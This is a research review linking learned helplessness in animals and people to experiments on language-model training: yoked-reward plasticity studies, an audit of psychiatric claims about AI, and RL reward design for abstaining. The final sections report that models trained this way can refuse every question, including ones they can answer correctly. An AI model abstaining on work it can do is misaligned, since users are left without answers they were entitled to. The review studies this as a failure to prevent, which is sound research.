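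The new account rests mainly on experiments in which male rats turned a wheel to end shocks to their tails. According to Baratta and colleagues, prolonged shock excites cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem. These cells release the chemical messenger serotonin in other parts of the brain, where it inhibits escape and increases fear. If the rat ends the shocks itself, the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, detects that relief depends on the rat's action and inhibits the brainstem cells. This inhibition does not occur when the rat has no control over the shocks.

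The deficit is brief because the brainstem cells stay oversensitive for only a few days after intense activity, until the receptors that normally restrain them work properly again. Drugs that activate these cells also produce the deficit in rats that have received no shocks, so it can occur without the animal learning anything about its actions.

In 2005, Amat and colleagues temporarily silenced the medial prefrontal cortex while rats received shocks they could or could not control, and later tested whether the rats would escape in a shuttle box. In a later experiment, they used a drug to activate the region instead. The two accounts predict different results for these experiments.

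| Treatment during the first shocks | Original account | Reversed account | Later escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, cortex silenced | Normal | Poor | Poor |
| No control, cortex silenced | Poor, or better if the cortex is needed to learn that actions are useless | Poor | Poor |
| No control, cortex activated | Poor | Normal | Normal |

The rats with a silenced cortex learned to turn the wheel as fast as other rats and ended their shocks just as well. They had no reason to learn that their actions were useless, but they later behaved like yoked rats. Maier explained in a press release from the US National Institute of Mental Health that control is "detected by the cortex, which then sends inhibitory signals to the brainstem" (NIMH, 2005).

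The original account could explain the effect of silencing the cortex if silencing prevented the rats from noticing that the wheel worked, so they concluded that it did not. But this does not explain why activating the cortex protected rats whose actions really were useless. These comparisons also avoid Church's objection, because each is made either among rats that had control or among yoked rats.

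Immunization appears to use the same pathway. Uncontrollable shocks do not normally activate the cells that run from the cortex to the brainstem, but they did in rats that had controlled shocks a week earlier. In one experiment, experience of control in adolescence still protected rats 56 days later. It also protected them from other kinds of stress, such as defeat by another rat. When researchers blocked protein production in the cortex after the first session, control still protected the rats from that session's shocks but not from later ones.

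Performing a successful response does not by itself protect an animal. Animals can learn a response as a habit or in a goal-directed way, and only goal-directed learning tracks how the outcome depends on the action. Blocking the goal-directed system in male rats removed the benefit of control without impairing their wheel-turning. Female rats turned the wheel as well as males but gained no protection, and their brain activity suggested that they had learned the response as a habit. A drug that shifted them to the goal-directed system protected them. The same distinction would apply to an experiment with yoked language models, because a model can learn a rewarded response without representing that the reward depends on it.

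Shock harms rats even when they can control it. Baratta and colleagues report that rats drank less sugar water and ran less after shocks whether or not they had control, and that stress hormones rose equally in both cases. Control changes only the effects that the relevant brain circuits regulate. Experiments that compare uncontrollable shock only with no shock therefore cannot show which effects come from a lack of control.

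### Evidence from people

In the early 1970s, researchers adapted the design for people, replacing shocks with loud noise or unsolvable anagrams. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (Tafet and Ortiz Alonso, 2025) reports that how people explain their lack of control influences how far helplessness spreads. A failure can affect more of a person's life if its cause seems lasting and general than if it seems temporary or specific.

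Limbachia, Morrow and colleagues (2021), in *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas*, gave pairs of people matched electric shocks with a loud buzz. One member of each pair could end the shocks by repeatedly pressing a button. The other was also told to press, but doing so had no effect. Participants without control pressed less, an average of 132 times compared with 173, and showed stronger responses in several brain regions that process threat. Skin conductance, a common measure of arousal, did not differ. The experiment supports the idea that control affects how people respond to stress, but it does not show that people became helpless afterwards, because the researchers did not test whether participants would later try to escape.

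### Are the rewards for trying too rare?

Yoking gives two subjects the same outcomes, but their attempts are not followed by success equally often. Relief usually follows when a dog with control presses a panel, but rarely when its yoked counterpart does. The yoked dog might therefore stop trying because success is rare, without forming any belief about control.

Teodorescu and Erev (2014), in *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence*, compared three possible reasons why people don't explore: outcomes are uncontrollable, exploring brings little reward on average, or exploring is seldom rewarded. The frequency of reward predicted behaviour better than perceived control or average reward did. They reproduced the results with a simple model in which people decide by recalling a small sample of past experiences.

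Suppose trying a new option uses up 1 point and has a 10% chance of returning 20, for an average gain of 1 point. A person who recalls five past attempts has a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of recalling no success, and will then stop exploring. Now suppose an attempt instead gains 1 point nine times in ten and loses 20 otherwise, for an average loss of 1.1 points. The same person has a 59% chance of recalling no loss, and will then keep exploring. This fits the results in *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, where Teodorescu and Erev found that people explored too little in some settings and too much in others, following the most frequent outcome.

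The rarity of success does not explain the results of the rat experiments. Rats with a silenced cortex turned the wheel to end their shocks as reliably as other rats, but later failed to escape. Yoked rats with an activated cortex escaped well, even though they had had no more success than other yoked rats. The theory may still describe how people decide whether to explore when they are not under prolonged stress.

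In *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, Hew and Bramley (2026) varied control and the ease of earning rewards separately. In their online game, 93 people tried to keep one slider, Z, inside a target zone by moving two others, X and Y. At each of 30 time steps in a round, players could move X or Y but would lose 1 point for doing so, and they earned 5 points if Z was in the zone. During three training rounds, some players had sliders with weak, erratic effects and a lot of noise. In the three test rounds, everyone had the same good control. Throughout the game, the target zone was twice as wide for some players as for others.

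Players trained with low control made 4.6 fewer moves in the test, a statistically significant difference. Players with the narrow zone made 0.7 fewer, which could easily be due to chance. Hew and Bramley conclude that rare rewards alone were not enough to produce helplessness in this task.

This is weaker evidence against the rare-reward explanation than it seems, because low control also made rewards rarer. The paper classifies every move in the training rounds by its effect on the reward, and these counts show how often a move was followed by a reward.

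| Training | Moves | Followed by a reward |
|---|---|---|
| High control, wide zone | 1,242 | 28% |
| High control, narrow zone | 1,454 | 17% |
| Low control, wide zone | 1,512 | 10% |
| Low control, narrow zone | 1,124 | 5% |

Low control reduced the share of rewarded moves from 22% to 8%, while the narrow zone reduced it only from 18% to 12%. If rarer rewards were the only cause, the narrow zone should have had roughly half the effect of low control, or about two fewer moves. The margin of error for the zone's effect runs from about four fewer moves to three more, so the result is compatible with rarer rewards being the only cause or not. A clearer test would vary control while keeping the share of rewarded moves equal.

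In both studies, people's stated sense of control was a poor guide to their behaviour. Teodorescu and Erev found no correlation between perceived control and helplessness. In the slider game, adding ratings of control and several other measures did not improve predictions of how often players acted. Moves that had no effect on the reward were associated with lower ratings of control but more moves in the test.

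### Control as a prior belief

Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan (2008), in *Psychiatry*, turned the expectation of control into a number that researchers can estimate from choices. Their model treats control as a prior belief about how predictable an action's outcome is. After a person has tried action $a$ a total of $N(a)$ times and received reward $r$ on $N(r,a)$ of them, the predicted probability of $r$ on the next try is

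$$P(r\mid a)=\frac{\alpha\,B(r)+N(r,a)}{\alpha+N(a)}.$$

$B(r)$ is the person's expectation before any experience, and it gives every reward the same probability. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly the person keeps to that expectation. If $\alpha$ is close to zero, the person expects an action to keep producing what it produced before, which is high control in the model. If $\alpha$ is large, past outcomes are of little use in predicting the next one.

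This belief determines whether exploring seems worthwhile. Suppose a slot machine pays between 1 and 5 points. It has paid 2 points twice and 4 points three times, an average of 3.2. A new machine has an expected payout of 3. The familiar machine is better with one pull left, whatever the value of $\alpha$, but with two pulls left the choice depends on the prior.

| Prior belief | Expected total, familiar machine first | Expected total, new machine first |
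|---|---|---|
| High control ($\alpha$ near 0) | 6.40 | 6.72 |
| Low control ($\alpha=20$) | 6.09 | 6.05 |

A player with high control can try the new machine and use it again if it pays 4 or 5. When control is low, one good payout barely helps predict the next, so finding it is worth almost nothing. A person who expects little control will therefore explore less, even if they have a normal desire for reward and plan sensibly.

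Huys and colleagues tested the model on 15 people with depression and 17 without. The participants chose among slot machines in 100 imaginary rooms. Payouts were erratic in the first 50 rooms and mostly reliable in the rest, so low control came before high control, as it did for the yoked dogs. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about hopelessness behaved as if they expected less control, and the relationship was much stronger in the second half. Estimates of control and sensitivity to reward together separated people with depression from the others with 83% accuracy, though in a sample of only 32.

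Huys and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out part of what control means. If every action reliably produced the same shock, outcomes would be perfectly predictable and control would be high under the model, although the subject could change nothing. The model also does not settle the dispute between the original and reversed accounts, since a yoked animal could have lowered its estimate of control or an animal with control could have raised its own.

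The four accounts suggest different remedies.

| Account | What the subject learns | From what experience | What would reverse or prevent helplessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original theory, 1967 | Actions do not affect outcomes, here or elsewhere | Shocks that end regardless of what it does | Making it perform a response that works |
| Reversed theory, 2016 | Actions do affect outcomes; passivity is unlearned | Ending shocks itself, through goal-directed learning | A few days' rest, or experience of control beforehand |
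| Rare rewards | Trying something new seldom pays | A small sample of past attempts | Frequent rewards for trying, even small ones |
| Prior belief about control | How predictable the outcomes of actions are | Erratic or reliable outcomes from repeated actions | Repeated actions with reliable outcomes |

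## Yoked language models: does uncontrollable reward harm later learning?

Two copies of a language model can start with identical weights, so a yoked experiment on them avoids Church's objection about individual differences. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) gave both copies in a pair the same rewards but let only one control them, then measured how fast each learned a new task. The copies with control learned faster. The yoked copies learned about as fast as copies that had received no rewards, so uncontrollable reward did little harm and the gap came mainly from the benefit of control.

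### One copy's rewards replayed to its twin

Schulz used Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and trained only 37.7 million of them. In the game, the model answers A or B at each of two turns, which allows four sequences. Schulz first taught the model to answer BA with supervised training, because post-training usually acts on behaviour that a model already has. All copies in the main experiment started from this checkpoint.

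Each copy then went through 64 updates, playing the game eight times per update. The copy with control had a 90% chance of earning a reward of 1 after BA and a 10% chance after any other sequence. The yoked copy received its twin's rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies lost 0.2 in reward for answering B at the first turn, to represent the effort of pressing a panel. The updates used REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline and no division by the standard deviation. Each update also included a supervised step on a second game, where the right answer was AB. This step was the same for every copy.

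The table gives the average reward after costs, where $r$ is the average reward that the twin earned.

| Answer | Copy with control | Yoked copy |
|---|---|---|
| BA | 0.7 | $r-0.2$ |
| BB | −0.1 | $r-0.2$ |
| AA or AB | 0.1 | $r$ |

The yoked copies' answers had no effect on their rewards but fully determined their costs, which were lower when they opened with A. In 4,096 plays across eight pairs, the copies with control answered BA 4,039 times and AA 23 times, while the yoked copies answered BA 634 times and AA 2,369 times. The yoked copies had learned to avoid the costly opening.

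As with the length penalties described earlier, a secondary reward term produced a habit when the main reward was uninformative. By these counts, about 89% of plays earned a reward, so in roughly two out of five batches the yoked copy received eight rewards of 1, and only the cost distinguished its answers.

### Faster learning on a new task

After the 64 updates, Schulz kept only the weights. Each copy started the test with a cleared prompt and a fresh optimizer. Schulz also rescaled the weights in a way that leaves a model's outputs unchanged, because scale alone can affect how fast a network trains. The new task was the same game with the letters X and Y. Each copy trained towards each of the four sequences in separate runs of 32 updates.

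Performance was expected reward minus expected cost. A copy's gain was its average performance after the first update and at later checks, minus its performance before training. The copies with control gained 4.02 points more than their twins (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16), where a point is 0.01 of net reward. The difference was positive in all eight pairs.

Relearning the practised sequence cannot explain all of this. When the target was the same letter twice, the copies with control started behind their twins, by 2.36 percentage points for one letter and 0.88 for the other. After four updates, they were ahead by 9.66 and 12.21 points. Subtracting the starting value slightly favours a copy that starts behind, but it cannot explain why that copy overtakes its twin. After 16 updates, both copies were close to the maximum, so they differed in plasticity but not in what Mao and colleagues call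 reachability, the performance that training can eventually attain.

The result held for eight newly trained starting checkpoints, with an average advantage of 3.02 points, and for four checkpoints of the larger Qwen3-1.7B, with an average of 3.90 points. The advantage was positive for every checkpoint. But when the target was the reverse of the rewarded sequence, the advantage across the eight new checkpoints was only 0.61 points, which may not differ from zero. Every copy had kept practising that reversed sequence in the second game, so there was less left to learn.

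### A forecast from the weights

A copy might learn faster because of the answers it starts with or because each training step moves its answers further. Schulz separated these explanations with a linear approximation. For a small change in the weights, the outputs $z$ change by nearly

$$z(\theta+\Delta\theta)\approx z(\theta)+J(\theta)\,\Delta\theta,$$

where the Jacobian $J$ records how strongly each weight affects each output. With the starting answers and the Jacobian, a program can simulate the 32 test updates without training the copy. Schulz saved the forecasts before the real test began. The table gives the range of the advantage over the four targets.

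| Source of the estimate | Advantage of the copy with control |
|---|---|
| Simulation with each copy's own answers and own Jacobian | 3.08 to 5.39 points |
| Simulation with each copy's own answers and the starting checkpoint's Jacobian | −1.44 to 0.38 points |
| Actual training | 3.27 to 5.39 points |

Swapping the twins' Jacobians reversed the predicted advantage, so training with control had changed how far a training step moved the answers. Testing the answers alone would not reveal this change, and the experiment does not show how reward learning produced it. The forecast also requires knowing the new task in advance, so it is not a general measure of plasticity.

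### A gain from control, or harm from its absence?

The difference between twins could come from a benefit to one or harm to the other. To find out which, Schulz trained reference copies that took the supervised steps on the second game but learned nothing from rewards. These copies correspond to the dogs that received no shocks before the test.

| Comparison | Difference in gain | 95% interval |
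|---|---|---|
| Control minus yoked | 3.24 points | 2.38 to 4.09 |
| Control minus reference | 3.81 points | 3.29 to 4.34 |
| Yoked minus reference | 0.56 points | −0.22 to 1.50 |

If uncontrollable rewards had harmed later learning, the yoked copies should have scored lower than the reference copies. They scored slightly higher, and the largest deficit within the interval is 0.22 points.

Unlike the yoked copies, the yoked dogs did far worse than the unshocked ones. Schulz sees a partial match with the reversed theory of helplessness, which also attributes the difference to what subjects with control learn. But both theories predict that yoked subjects will do worse than unshocked ones, and the yoked copies did not. The paper therefore treats the copies' gain as a second effect of control, separate from the stress response in animals.

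Learning to avoid the penalty may have helped the yoked copies learn the new task faster, which could have offset any harm from the uncontrollable rewards. The comparison measures only the net effect. Training another group with yoked rewards but no penalty would separate the two effects.

The test also could not detect the failure seen in helpless animals, which do not try the response that works. The program calculated the expected reward from the probabilities of all four sequences, so even a sequence that the copy would almost never produce contributed to every update. The experiment therefore measured how fast the copies learned from complete feedback. A yoked copy might still do worse when it has to find the rewarded answer itself.

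### The same answers for both copies

Control also changed what the copies practised, since one twin answered BA almost every time and the other rarely did. Schulz trained clones on the answers that the copies with control had given, in the same order, but without the rewards for individual plays. The clones gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, compared with 3.81 for the copies with control, so practice alone can produce much of the benefit.

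A second experiment removed this difference by fixing the answers in advance for both copies, which also avoids a problem with an earlier yoked design. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of game-playing agents on identical data, but only one agent in each pair chose the moves. The passive agent usually failed to learn the game. The researchers attribute this mainly to wrong estimates for moves that were rare in the data, because the passive agent could not try those moves and correct the estimates. They tested each agent on the game it had trained on, so the experiment does not show how yoking affects later learning.

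In Schulz's second experiment, 16 pairs of model copies trained on the same prescribed answers in the same order. Each batch of eight plays contained BA twice and exactly two rewards of 1, and no answer carried a penalty. The copy with control received its rewards for the two BA answers. The other copy received its rewards for two plays chosen regardless of the answers. The first copy had control in the sense used in animal studies, even though neither copy chose its answers.

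The test was a new game with three turns, three options per turn, a new prompt format and new tokens. This time the copies learned by supervised training on the correct sequence. Over the first eight updates, the copies with control gained 8.67 percentage points more probability than their twins (interval 7.71 to 9.45), and the difference was positive in all 16 pairs.

The copies with control also started 2.92 points higher. The gain excludes this lead, but the lead may still have helped, because an unlikely sequence gains probability faster as it becomes more likely. If the copies started near the chance level of 1 in 27, or 3.7%, this lead would matter. Schulz acknowledges the problem, and this experiment has no forecast from the weights that could resolve it.

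### Control or consistent updates?

The second experiment matched the answers and the number of rewards, but it did not match the direction of the updates. With a leave-one-out baseline and two rewards among eight plays, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{rewarded}}=1-\tfrac17=\tfrac67,\qquad A_{\text{unrewarded}}=0-\tfrac27=-\tfrac27.$$

In the copy with control, both BA answers always have an advantage of 6/7. Over 64 updates, these advantages add up to about 110. In the other copy, each play has one chance in four of a reward, so its expected advantage is

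$$\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac67-\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac27=0.$$

If the draws are random, the advantages of the BA answers add up to zero on average, give or take about 5. The copy without control therefore received random rewards in the sense used earlier. Each of its updates was about as large as those of the copy with control, but they mostly cancelled out.

The advantage may therefore depend on control or only on 64 updates in a consistent direction, and Schulz leaves this question open. The clones are evidence for consistency, because they had no control over any reward and still gained nearly as much. A copy whose rewarded sequence changed every few updates would test this better, since it would have control without a lasting direction.

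The experiments also compare only the two extremes, a reward that depends entirely on the model's answers and one that doesn't depend on them at all. Schulz expects intermediate cases to have intermediate effects, so a noisy grader would make a model learn more slowly in its next round of training. Developers could test this in an ordinary training run by randomly reassigning the rewards for a growing share of prompts. So far, the evidence comes from two small models playing toy games, with most of their weights frozen.

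### Plasticity loss under changing targets

Other research has found serious damage from earlier training, but after far longer runs. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image classifiers on thousands of two-class tasks in succession. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model.

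Dohare and colleagues also used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot, changing the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The robot walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance collapsed after about 3 million steps. A yoked copy in the button game trained on only 512 plays, so the small effect there does not show that long training on uncontrollable rewards is harmless.

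Changing targets do the most damage when the same input keeps requiring a different output. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a network to memorize random labels for images of digits, then repeatedly replaced the labels with new random ones. With Adam's default settings, the network soon stopped learning. Each change of labels enlarged the gradients, and Adam's running estimate of their size adjusted too slowly, so the steps became far too big. Different settings prevented this.

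Networks can lose plasticity even when the optimizer is stable. In Lyle and colleagues' tests, older networks reduced their error on new targets more slowly but did not get stuck at a higher error. Training on changing targets also made the error surface sharper, and so harder to descend, than random steps of the same size did. This may help explain why yoked copies lose little plasticity, since their reward updates, like the random steps, have no consistent direction, although the model and the prompt still shape those updates.

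Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, found that training on fixed random labels can even make image networks learn faster afterwards, because the weights align with the main patterns in the images. The labels carry no information about the images, but they push the network in the same direction each time an image repeats. Together with the harm from changing labels, this supports the idea that consistent targets matter for later learning even when they are uninformative.

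The type of algorithm also matters. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) studied game-playing agents that learn to predict future reward. In games with very rare rewards, the internal features of some agents collapsed until the network could hardly tell one situation from another. When no reward comes, a network that predicts reward still has a target of zero, which it can fit by ignoring its input. A policy gradient without a critic has no such target. PPO has a critic that predicts reward, so PPO could be more vulnerable.

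In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to the observations and actions of simulated robots. The noise could speed up plasticity loss on harder tasks but help sustain plasticity on easier ones. On the harder tasks, periodically resetting the network helped more as the observations became noisier. They did not test noisy rewards, which would be closer to yoking.

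In language models, the clearest evidence comes from long training on text. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn and regularly tested how fast copies learned Vietnamese. All the models eventually learned more slowly, but this happened later in the larger ones. Three small models also slowed down when trained on a constant mixture of the languages, so the slowdown doesn't require abrupt changes of language.

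Springer, Goyal and colleagues found a related problem in OLMo-1B (*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, 2025). After instruction tuning, a version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on several benchmarks than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They found no such effect in the 7-billion-parameter model up to 3 trillion tokens.

Consistent training can also last too long. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on worked mathematics solutions for either 2 or 32 passes through the data. After 32 passes, the model scored slightly higher on MATH-500 (15.8% against 15.2%) but had much lower entropy (0.024 against 0.184), and it then improved much less from reinforcement learning. This supports Schulz's point that current scores can hide differences in plasticity. It also suggests that the benefit of consistent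 updates may reverse in longer training.

### What would count as helplessness in a machine?

Researchers have described AI systems as anxious, addicted and helpless. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a three-part standard for claiming that a state in a machine corresponds to a psychiatric process in people.

| Criterion | What a study must establish | Evidence |
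|---|---|---|
| Cause | The machine's history changed it | A difference from an identical copy without that history, a test of what the machine can or tends to do, and a record of whether the change lasts |
| Alternatives | Only a process shared with people explains the change | A separate test for each other explanation, such as imitation of text, a played character or general damage |
| Correspondence | The process is the one claimed | Results that fit one theory of the human process and contradict its rivals |

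Imitation is the most serious alternative explanation for language models, because their training text describes how people react to trauma and fill in questionnaires. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read accounts of traumatic events and fell partway back after it read a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked models from three other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts. All three models' predictions matched both of GPT-4's changes in direction and size. GPT-4's answers could therefore have come from an anxiety-like state or from plausibly continuing the text, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

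This kind of forecast works only when the cause is text in the prompt. When training has put the state into the weights, Schulz and Scheuber propose testing a "told copy", which is the model from before that training with the training history in its prompt. If the told copy changes in the same way as the trained model, a description is enough to produce the effect. If it does not, the result is informative only when the copy can use such descriptions on another task.

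Their audit applied the standard to 43 studies, of which 31 used psychiatric terms for a machine.

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 11 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Alternatives (one study not applicable) | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Correspondence | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 |

None of the studies of language models had used a forecast or a told copy to rule out imitation. In 12 of the 13 contradicted cases, a description, an instruction or a change in the input's content was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect. One study called agents helpless because they stopped acting when trapped among punishing outcomes. It compared them with agents of other designs, so it could not show that the trap caused the inaction.

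Two language models did the coding, and no human coder has checked it. They agreed on the overall class of 41 studies but less often on the alternatives criterion. The audit also includes the yoked experiments, which share an author with it. According to the audit, these experiments used identical copies and produced a lasting change through rewards alone, but their result is untested because there was no told copy. A told copy of Qwen3-0.6B would read the record of its twin's plays and rewards before learning the new task, though this would be a useful comparison only if such a small model can use the record.

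## Guessing, abstaining and refusing: what models learn about giving up

A language model that cannot solve a problem can guess or reply "I don't know". Most verifiable rewards give 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Developers can make the rewards differ by penalizing wrong answers or rewarding abstention, but training then sometimes produces a model that abstains on every problem.

### Why guessing never loses

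If the model has a probability $p$ of answering correctly, an attempt earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0. Attempting therefore earns more on average if $p > 0$ and the same if $p = 0$. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same pattern in the scoring rules of four benchmarks. On the two with multiple-choice questions, even a random guess scores higher on average than abstaining.

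Under GRPO, abstaining loses ground only through groups that contain a success. In such a group, wrong answers and abstentions receive the same penalty. But the right answer usually begins much as the wrong ones do, so reinforcing it makes attempts in general more likely. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, every advantage is zero. (A length penalty would break that tie in favour of abstaining, because "I don't know" is short.)

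*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train two models on factual questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset. The table gives the shares of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers on the test questions.

| Reward for right, abstaining, wrong | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7%, 6.0%, 55.3% | 23.0%, 32.5%, 44.5% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 56.3%, 0.0%, 43.7% | 37.0%, 0.0%, 63.0% |
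| 1, 0, −1 | 34.9%, 53.6%, 11.5% | 11.9%, 83.0%, 5.1% |

With the right-or-wrong reward, abstentions disappeared early in training. Before training, Qwen abstained on a third of the questions. Afterwards, its share of right answers was 14 percentage points higher and its share of wrong answers was 18.5 points higher.

### Where the threshold lies

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and abstaining earns $c$. Attempting is better only if $p>c$. With $c=0.4$, a question that the model gets right 30% of the time earns 0.3 for an attempt and 0.4 for abstaining. If a wrong answer instead costs $\lambda$ and abstaining earns 0, attempting is better when $p-\lambda(1-p)>0$, which gives

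$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 82% for a penalty of 4.5. The two designs are equivalent, because adding $\lambda$ to every reward and dividing by $1+\lambda$ turns the penalty into a reward of $c=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ for abstaining.

*TIAR* (2026) criticizes rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer because they fix the success rate above which attempting is better than abstaining at 50%, regardless of how hard the questions are. It instead varies the reward for abstaining from +1, when every attempt at a question fails, to −1, when every attempt succeeds. But at a success rate of 50%, abstaining and attempting both still earn 0 on average, so the threshold does not move. The change only widens the gap in average reward between the two options at other success rates.

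*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses labels that mark which questions have an answer. On answerable questions, "I don't know" earns −1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so guessing scores higher than abstaining even when the model has no chance of being right. On unanswerable ones, abstaining earns 0.3, or 1 if the model also explains correctly what is missing. This trains a model to recognize faulty questions but not the limits of its own ability.

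A lenient grader lowers the threshold at which attempting an answer earns more reward on average than abstaining. If abstaining earns a reward of $c$ and the grader accepts a share $\rho$ of wrong answers, attempting is better once the probability of being correct, $p$, exceeds $(c-\rho)/(1-\rho)$. With an abstention reward of 0.85 and a grader that accepts half of all wrong answers, the threshold drops from 85% to 70%. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a Qwen model trained with that abstention reward abstained on 38% of questions and got 16% wrong when an answer key set the rewards. When another language model judged the answers without a key, the Qwen model abstained on 17% and got 33% wrong.

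Dividing by the group's standard deviation interferes with the threshold too. If a group contains one abstention and seven wrong answers, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 0.01 or 0.85. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* left out the division for this reason. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which a model has almost stopped answering. Each group of $G$ rollouts then contains at most one answer, whose advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Training therefore favours answering wherever the chance of success exceeds 50%, even if the designer chose a penalty of 4.5 to set the threshold at 82%.

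### How abstaining takes over

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base a reward of 0.4 for abstaining on mathematics problems. With an ordinary policy gradient and leave-one-out baselines, the model ended up abstaining on every training problem. With GracefulRL, a method they designed to prevent this, it solved 21% of the problems and abstained on 58%. At those rates, the average reward is 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.44, slightly more than the 0.40 for always abstaining, so always abstaining was not the best policy available.

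A simple model shows how training gets there. Let $a$ be the probability that the model attempts a problem and $p$ the probability that an attempt succeeds. The expected reward is $ap+(1-a)c$. Its slope with respect to the log-odds of attempting is

$$a(1-a)(p-c),$$

and the gradient that improves the attempts themselves is $a\,\nabla_\theta p$. Early in training, $p$ is often below $c$, so the model attempts less. Fewer attempts mean less practice, so $p$ also rises more slowly.

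Suppose the model starts with a success rate of 10% and could reach 60% with practice. If the attempt rate $a$ falls to 1% before the success rate $p$ passes 40%, the gradient that improves its attempts is a hundredth as large as it would be if the model always tried. About 92% of groups of eight then contain only abstentions, so their rewards are tied. The few remaining attempts mostly fail and earn less reward on average than abstaining, so the model is unlikely to get the practice it needs to reach 60%.

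A maze experiment by Arora and colleagues shows how narrow the workable range can be. A small network could either head for a goal that was always reachable within the time limit or move to a nearby safe square.

| Payment for the safe square | Result with a leave-one-out baseline |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | The network stops using the safe square |
| 0.2, close to its initial success rate | Some successes, but progress soon stalls |
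| 0.3 or more | The network always goes to the safe square |

GRPO also collapsed to the safe square at a reward of 0.4. Entropy bonuses did not help, and the largest one made the leave-one-out version fail every maze instead.

Gao and colleagues observed a similar collapse, which they call the "abstention trap", with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Early in training, the most common groups that influenced abstention contained only errors and abstentions, and abstaining always has a positive advantage in these groups. With batches of 64, the model soon abstained on everything. The models in the earlier table did not collapse completely, but Qwen's share of right answers fell by about half.

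A model can also permanently stop abstaining. Gao and colleagues first trained a model with a right-or-wrong reward, then rewarded abstaining only in a second stage. Its abstention rate stayed at 0% because no rollout contained an abstention for the new reward to reinforce.

### Silence on questions the model can answer

Abstaining can spread from hard questions to easy ones. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of factual questions it usually got right and ones it usually got wrong, with a penalty for errors. The model's first token committed it to answering or refusing. On 500 held-out questions that the model knew, its median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to under 1% within ten updates in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

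In a control run with the reward signal removed from the hard questions and everything else unchanged, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at practically 100%. The hard questions were therefore the reason the easy ones went unanswered.

A model can learn to refuse every question because its tendency to answer or refuse is shared across questions. If each question had its own parameter and the KL penalty were weak, training would learn the right choice for each. But suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −4.5 and a refusal 0, and the model has a success rate of 90% on half the questions and 20% on the other half. Answering earns an average of 0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one, so the combined updates move a shared parameter towards refusing. As the model learns to refuse everything, the average reward rises from −1.475 to 0, which looks like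 progress in a training log, although answering only the easy questions would earn 0.225.

A KL penalty does not prevent this, because its gradient shrinks along with the reward gradient as answers become rare. Swapping the two distributions in the penalty would avoid the problem, because the penalty would then grow without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero.

A model that stops answering can start again later. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter version nearly stopped answering within ten updates and stayed that way for about 6,000. Its median probability of answering the easy questions then returned to 100%, although the mean reached only 65%.

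### Keeping attempts and abstentions in the sample

GracefulRL replaces the expected reward with

$$(1-c)\log P(\text{success})+c\,\log P(\text{no error}).$$

The rarer a success is, the more weight the logarithm gives it. The table shows the method applied to a group with one right answer, five abstentions and two wrong answers, using $c=0.4$ and leaving out the small smoothing constant.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | GracefulRL advantage |
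|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Abstained | 0.4 | +0.025 | −0.058 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.375 | −0.125 |

The ordinary advantage reinforces abstaining even though the group has just shown that the problem is solvable. GracefulRL makes abstaining slightly less likely.

The new objective also changes the ideal policy. If $p$ is fixed and below $c$, the ideal attempt rate is $(1-c)/(1-p)$, found by setting the derivative to zero. With $c=0.4$ and a success rate of 10%, the ideal policy attempts the problem two thirds of the time, whereas a policy that maximises expected reward never attempts it. GracefulRL therefore allows some bad guesses so that the model keeps practising.

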